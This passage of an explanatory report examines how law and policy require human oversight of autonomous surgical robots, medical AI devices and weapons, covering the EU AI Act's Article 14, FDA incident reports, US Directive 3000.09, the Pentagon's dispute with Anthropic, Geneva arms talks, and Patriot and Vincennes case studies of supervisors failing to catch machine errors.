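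Rule 22, one of the regulation's classification rules, takes autonomy into account quite directly. It puts a treatment device in class III, the highest class, if its built-in diagnostic function significantly determines how it manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. An automated insulin system can therefore be in the highest class in Europe but the middle class in the United States.

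Rule 22 does not seem to cover a robot that mills bone along a path the surgeon has set, because that robot makes no diagnosis. It might well cover a robot that examines tissue during the operation and works out what to remove.

### Article 14: a person who can say stop

The EU's AI Act will add requirements for human oversight. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's certificate if the AI is itself the device or serves as a safety component. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

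- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

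The hospital has duties too. It must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 describes a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't have to approve each action. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow less oversight than that. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the act has no similar rule for a surgical robot's incision.

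A "safe state" is also harder to define in surgery than in a factory. If a robot stops halfway through milling a bone, the patient can wait for the surgeon to continue, but stopping with a clamp half closed on an artery may be unsafe. The maker has to work out how the robot can stop safely at each stage of the operation.

Some of the most familiar autonomous devices may fall outside Article 14. The act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An older defibrillator or milling robot might not qualify as AI, even though it shocks or cuts by itself, but a camera arm with a neural network probably would.

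### The new date, and what may change before it

These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

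The AI Act is meant to apply together with device law, but the omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular requirements of the act where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Article 14 might then bind makers of surgical robots only through whatever the Commission wrote into those rules, so it may never apply to them in its present form.

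The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore does not apply to a loitering munition or to a surgical robot that only an army uses. If a company sells the same robot to civilian hospitals, the act covers it there.

### Reports after something goes wrong

Testing before sale can't reveal every fault, so regulators also rely on reports of problems during use. In the United States, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause harm if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and individual doctors can report voluntarily. In the EU, makers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death.

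*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) is the best-known early count of American reports on surgical robots. It covers 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, mostly about the da Vinci, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. In about one report in seven, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient. Another 8.6% described instruments moving or operating unintentionally, on robots that had almost no autonomy.

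The count is now mainly of historical interest because it covers older machines that surgeons controlled continuously. It also relies on reports that show a robot was present when something went wrong, but not that the robot was the cause. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, and several reports may describe the same incident.

### The TruDi reports

The most prominent recent case has the same weaknesses. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI in medical devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted in full under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main example was TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. TruDi isn't a robot in the sense used here, because the surgeon moves the instruments, but a robot that cuts by itself depends on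 the same kind of information.

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten people had been injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the location of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

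Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Acclarent, the subsidiary that sold the system, denies the patients' allegations.

The rise is large enough to need explaining, but its cause can't be determined from the reports. Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it ten times as often, a similar rise in reports would be unsurprising. Lawsuits and publicity can also lead people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Isolating the AI's effect would require the number of operations and the system's records of where it placed each instrument.

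Medtronic also disputes what reports about its AI-assisted heart monitors mean. At least 16 alleged that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, but declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

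Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. About 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have had nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may not have been able to tell. A surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place may not know whether the camera, the registration or the algorithm was at fault.

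### Recalls and the people who check

Recalls are somewhat better evidence than individual reports, because a recall means the maker or the FDA has concluded that something needs fixing. According to Reuters, a 2025 study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, roughly twice the rate for devices under similar FDA rules.

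Early recalls could mean the devices had too little testing before sale. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of most AI-enabled devices don't have to test them on patients and can instead cite older devices that had no AI. But a recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use, and software makes some faults easier to find and fix.

The FDA has fewer people to examine such devices. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI scientists, whose work included trying to "break" devices' algorithms, lost about 15 of them in 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

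The August 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. That could work if monitoring were much better than the present reports, for instance if makers had to supply complete records of what their devices did and how often people used them. The FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote the paper, had lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

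## What human judgment do military rules require over autonomous weapons?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, or even to be watching when the weapon attacks.

The Pentagon writes the rules for American weapons, reviews the weapons and then uses them. No outside body has to approve them, as one must for surgical robots. The president ordered a rewrite of the rules in June 2026, but it had not appeared in public by early December, so this section examines the 2023 text.

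### What "appropriate" means

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise human judgment. Because the rule includes commanders, that judgment may come from someone who is far from the weapon and who may have finished deciding before launch.

The directive sets no fixed level of judgment. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and says the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A ship's gun firing at missiles presumably needs a different level from a drone searching a town.

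The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, and the phrase appears nowhere in it. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Human judgment means involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

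Pentagon officials have helped sustain the belief. In June 2026, one told Bloomberg, in the story that NDTV carried, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is accurate, it describes the department's current practice, which the department could change without violating its own directive.

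The directive does set some firmer limits. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. This matters most for loitering munitions, whose risk to bystanders depends heavily on where they search and for how long. The controls must also show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

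Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive doesn't explain what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who determines it. The first objection is fair, but the second is only partly fair, because for the most autonomous weapons the directive does name the officials who must be satisfied.

### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, when it becomes available for operational use. Three senior officials must agree each time.

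| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training allow for it |
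| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

At the first review, the officials also check that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and that the design and planned use account for risks to people and things that aren't targets. At the second, they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

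Reviewers can approve a weapon that may sometimes attack the wrong thing. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Medical regulators also accept some harm in exchange for a benefit. But the FDA published its reasons for approving Sedasys, including what went wrong in the trial, and the Pentagon does not publish the level of error it considers acceptable for a given weapon.

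Approval covers a particular version of a weapon. A new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one generally requires both reviews too. On paper, this guards better against gradual increases in autonomy than the FDA's 510(k) route.

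The rule also applies when a commander changes a weapon's mode. A commander facing jamming, for example, may want to let a semi-autonomous drone attack without an operator's approval. The directive forbids this unless senior officials have approved it or the use falls under an exemption.

### Weapons that skip the reviews

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
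- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect occupied bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by attacking equipment such as missiles when an attack is very fast or comes in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by disabling its electronics.

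The first exemption is probably the broadest. A drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, so most of the AI-guided drones now flying in Ukraine would not need senior review if they belonged to the US military.

The second covers guns like the Phalanx. It requires an operator who can intervene, although five seconds leaves little time. Targeted equipment can also have people inside, as when a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003 after classifying them as missiles. Even so, Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for this kind of defence "may be legitimate".

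Weapons exempt from senior review must still undergo testing and legal review and allow for appropriate human judgment. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A gun that defends a ship against missiles needs no senior review, but the same gun would need one if the Navy wanted it to select people on a beach as targets.

### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver covers the senior reviews and the list of things the reviewers verify, but not the separate rules on human judgment, legal review and the law of war. A weapon could therefore reach the battlefield without the three senior approvals, but it would still need a legal review.

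Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The requirement will also apply to any directive that replaces this one.

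Nobody outside the government knows how often the Pentagon has used the reviews or the waiver. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had needed a senior review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Under a law that runs through 2029, the defence committees now receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so their members should know considerably more than the public.

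### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the rules indirectly became the subject of a lawsuit. The Pentagon had begun using Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, in connection with military operations in 2024. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

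Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he also accepted that the military, not companies, must make operational decisions. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Anthropic's Claude for such weapons but would not accept a supplier's veto over lawful uses, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. US policy permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so "all lawful uses" could include them. If the policy instead required a human in the loop, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have limited the Pentagon very little.

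The talks failed. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record the government produced to justify these steps "slim".

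Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic (2026) challenged the designations in two courts. They reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

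ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

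Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full Washington court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, given its record in similar cases.

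The judges were interpreting procurement law and the right to free speech, not deciding how much human judgment a weapon needs. The practical question was whether a supplier may set a stricter limit than the Pentagon's own. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best case against allowing this, arguing that a military can't plan if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its product is unreliable, and medical companies often restrict how their devices are used.

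### The April targeting doctrine

While the lawsuits were under way, the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to NDTV, the unpublished April text foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This appears in a chapter about the future and doesn't authorise any weapon. Any autonomous weapon that followed from it would still need the directive's reviews, unless an exemption or waiver applied. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

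Whether monitoring gives people any real influence would depend on how fast the AI acts and how many actions one person has to watch.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The deadline was therefore September 3.

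The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, as AP reports. It does not specify whether the reviews count as unnecessary barriers.

A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked six questions, covering protection against friendly fire, harm to civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff working on civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or local civilians, hoping the host country would then expel American forces or close its airspace to them. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal that weakness, because it appears only when an opponent is trying to cause the mistake.

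Three months after the deadline, no new text was public, though one may exist. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the law requires it only to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act on June 10. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove them on its own. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

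The committee also tried to make the phrase more concrete. Under its text, weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Taken literally, the first two requirements are stricter than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Armies most want a drone to act alone when it has lost its radio link, but nobody can supervise it then. The rule's effect would depend on whether the Pentagon could satisfy it with a weapon that can be supervised only while its link works.

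The records would help investigators wherever the weapon or its data survived. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, a rough military counterpart to the FDA's reports on medical devices. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Testing is a weak point because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

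None of this is law yet. Negotiators were still reconciling the House and Senate versions in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's prospects uncertain because Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and lawmakers disagree about defence spending and possible further action against Iran.

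### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets a deadline of January 7 for sending the president a proposed commander and a date of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating.

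The president can create the command without new legislation, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require it, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate draft includes a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for including one in the final act looks doubtful.

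The command would give autonomous weapons a four-star advocate inside the Pentagon but would not change the directive's reviews. The Army has already ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems by fiscal 2028. Its October 1 order includes autonomous "fires", the military term for weapons such as artillery and missiles, but it is unclear from that label whether a person will select the targets.

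### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires countries to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when a country studies, develops, buys or adopts the weapon. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, but the American directive also requires legal reviews.

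Lawyers reviewing a rifle mainly ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a military target. They can leave the soldier responsible for telling fighters from civilians and refraining from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. When software selects the target, it does some of that work, so the lawyers also need to know how well it recognises targets, in what surroundings, and how it behaves when it is wrong. They might approve a radar-hunting drone for use over open desert but not over a city.

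A review can also go out of date. If engineers retrain the software, the weapon may recognise different things even though it looks the same. The American directive requires further testing after software changes, and a legal review of both new purchases and modifications.

The main weakness of Article 36 is that each country judges its own weapons. Countries do not have to publish the results, no international body checks them, and only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure. Rushed reviews may become another problem. In September 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a gun that shoots down small drones, but it would be short for a weapon whose lawfulness depends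 on how a neural network behaves in unfamiliar places.

### Britain and China

Britain's wording is close to the American wording, and it doesn't require a human to approve every strike either. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle, but involvement need not mean approval. The policy accepts that people can sometimes exercise control by setting a weapon's operating limits in advance, and that real-time supervision could in some cases be an unnecessary constraint.

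China's position sounds stricter, but it covers only weapons that hardly any military would want. In 2018 its diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. China's position paper that year defined such weapons as having all of five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. The Harpys that China bought in the 1990s don't fit this definition, because they don't learn.

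A Chinese working paper from 2022 separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people keep control and can suspend them. In theory, this would put a human on the loop. China has not published rules comparable to the American directive's on which officials check a weapon or what they must verify, so outsiders can't tell how the principle affects what its army buys.

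### Geneva: rules, but perhaps not a treaty

International talks have mostly taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Countries agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, met informally from 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2017. The forum works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

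From 2023 the group had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument that might or might not be legally binding. On November 21, 2026, governments went further and agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments still have not decided whether it will be binding. The article also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules.

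This is real but modest progress after 13 years of discussion. The experts still have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and two of the countries most likely to use such weapons do not want binding limits. The text can become binding only if neither country blocks it or if it moves to another forum, which could adopt a stricter treaty without them.

### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

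The American government rejects a ban partly because it thinks autonomy can save lives. In a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that software which identifies, selects and attacks targets can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It also suggested that machines could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car, while a robot could wait for more information because losing a robot does not kill anyone.

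The argument is plausible, and a ban made without considering it could leave armies with cruder weapons. But the strongest evidence for precision comes from weapons that hit targets a person has chosen. Hitting a target is a different task from selecting one, so a missile's reliability in striking a marked vehicle is little evidence that software can distinguish an army lorry from a civilian one. No public data compare civilian deaths from autonomous strikes with those from similar strikes that people approved.

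Better targeting software may also lead armies to strike more often, so a lower risk per strike doesn't guarantee fewer deaths overall. AP notes that the number of civilians killed soared in Gaza and Lebanon while Israel used AI to help track targets. However, those tools assisted people and did not fire by themselves, and many other factors in the war could explain the deaths.

The second reason American officials give is that the United States may be compelled to build such weapons if its competitors do. They also prefer voluntary commitments to new law. The State Department issued a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later.

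### The case for limits or a ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, on how long, how widely and how often a weapon may attack, and on use where civilians are present. It also proposes that humans supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

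Human Rights Watch likewise wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, or that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under rules that ensure such control. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that have called for a preemptive ban, while Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 in 2023 that wanted a treaty combining prohibitions with restrictions.

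Supporters of a ban argue that software may not recognise when a person is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and attacking such a person is illegal. Better software could eventually weaken this objection. They also argue that a machine should not determine that a particular human being will die, however accurate it is. Figures on accuracy will not persuade someone who accepts this second argument, but people who care only about how many civilians die may find a ban hard to justify if the machines turn out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

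The two sides disagree more about weapons that select people, which the American directive allows after review, than about weapons that attack equipment. The directive's exemptions for supervised defence cover only equipment targets, and Human Rights Watch is willing to tolerate weapons of that kind.

A ban on targeting people would not always protect bystanders, though. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, so such a ban would not have covered it. The Red Cross's proposed limit on use around civilians might have. Restrictions on where and when autonomous weapons are used may do more to protect bystanders than restrictions on whether they target people or objects.

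Any treaty would also be hard to verify, since a drone that needs human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their code. Inspectors could more easily check whether a country has a review process, keeps attack records and trains its operators. Compliance with export rules would be even easier to monitor. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive currently permits foreign sales of autonomous weapons under existing procedures, and that the United States no longer has exclusive control over the weapons once they are sold.

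## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

Human supervisors often miss the machine's mistakes, especially when they have little time and see only what the machine displays. The Pentagon exempts ships' defensive guns from senior review on condition that an operator can intervene, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on an overseer to notice when a system malfunctions. Both rules depend on people to catch mistakes reliably. The best-documented test of that reliability in war involved the American Patriot missile system. In 2003, Patriot batteries with trained crews at the controls shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

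### The Tornado

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He explains that the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot covers lower airspace, where there are many more objects and it is easier to mistake one for another.

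Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was beginning its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a nearby Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that the software identified such missiles partly by their flight path. The criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

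The crew saw the aircraft only as a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed, killing the pilot and the navigator.

Several things that could have corrected the error had already failed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. According to FlightGlobal, the battery's crew was newly trained and monitoring up to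 50 tracks.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a human was in the loop. Their approval was a weak safeguard because they based it on the machine's classification and an unanswered query. Neither showed that the aircraft was friendly and had a broken transponder.

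### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. Hawley writes that they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, with this arrangement in place, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

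The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports one of two accounts of how it happened, the official summary by US Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

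In Hawley's version, interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker to search for the missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

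If Hawley is right, the officer thought he was in the loop, with one more decision to make before anything was fired, but he was only on the loop, and the system could fire without that decision. The precaution commanders added after the Tornado incident made this mistake possible, because making the system ready was now enough for it to fire.

The second battery's agreement may also have been weak evidence, because both crews could have been seeing the effects of the same interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce false "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft.

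The sources also differ about discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if the Army did not follow the board's recommendation. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case.

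### Trained to trust the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success in the war against its main target, ballistic missiles. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board also found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries were badly connected to the rest of the air defences.

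The board's third criticism was that the Patriot operated largely automatically and the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But real targets were so rare that, by Hawley's count, two of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew that believed the system every time would have been right in nine cases out of 11 and would have had little reason to suspect the other two.

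Hawley had predicted the problem in an unpublished paper in 1992. He argues that people are very poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works. They lose concentration, and when something goes wrong they have to work out what is happening before they can intervene. The general who asked for his help after the war described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official classification.

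He blames the Army for cutting crews' training and experience after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. *Machine Failing* argues that better crews probably would not have helped much, since even experts would have had very little time and information to overrule the system. It attributes more of the failure to how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

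The two explanations are compatible, and the British inquiry supports both. Better training might have taught the crew that shot down the Tornado to wait, but it would not have given them the missing codes.

### When the machine is right and the crew is wrong

Supervisors can also reject or misread correct information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would.

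Official investigations blamed mainly stress and human error. *Machine Failing* traces part of the error to the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during combat by subtracting altitude readings taken at different times. An engineer who had served on ships with similar systems had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator during development.

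The problem recurred in December 2024, when another American warship, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable. They found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in the command centre could not help him regain it.

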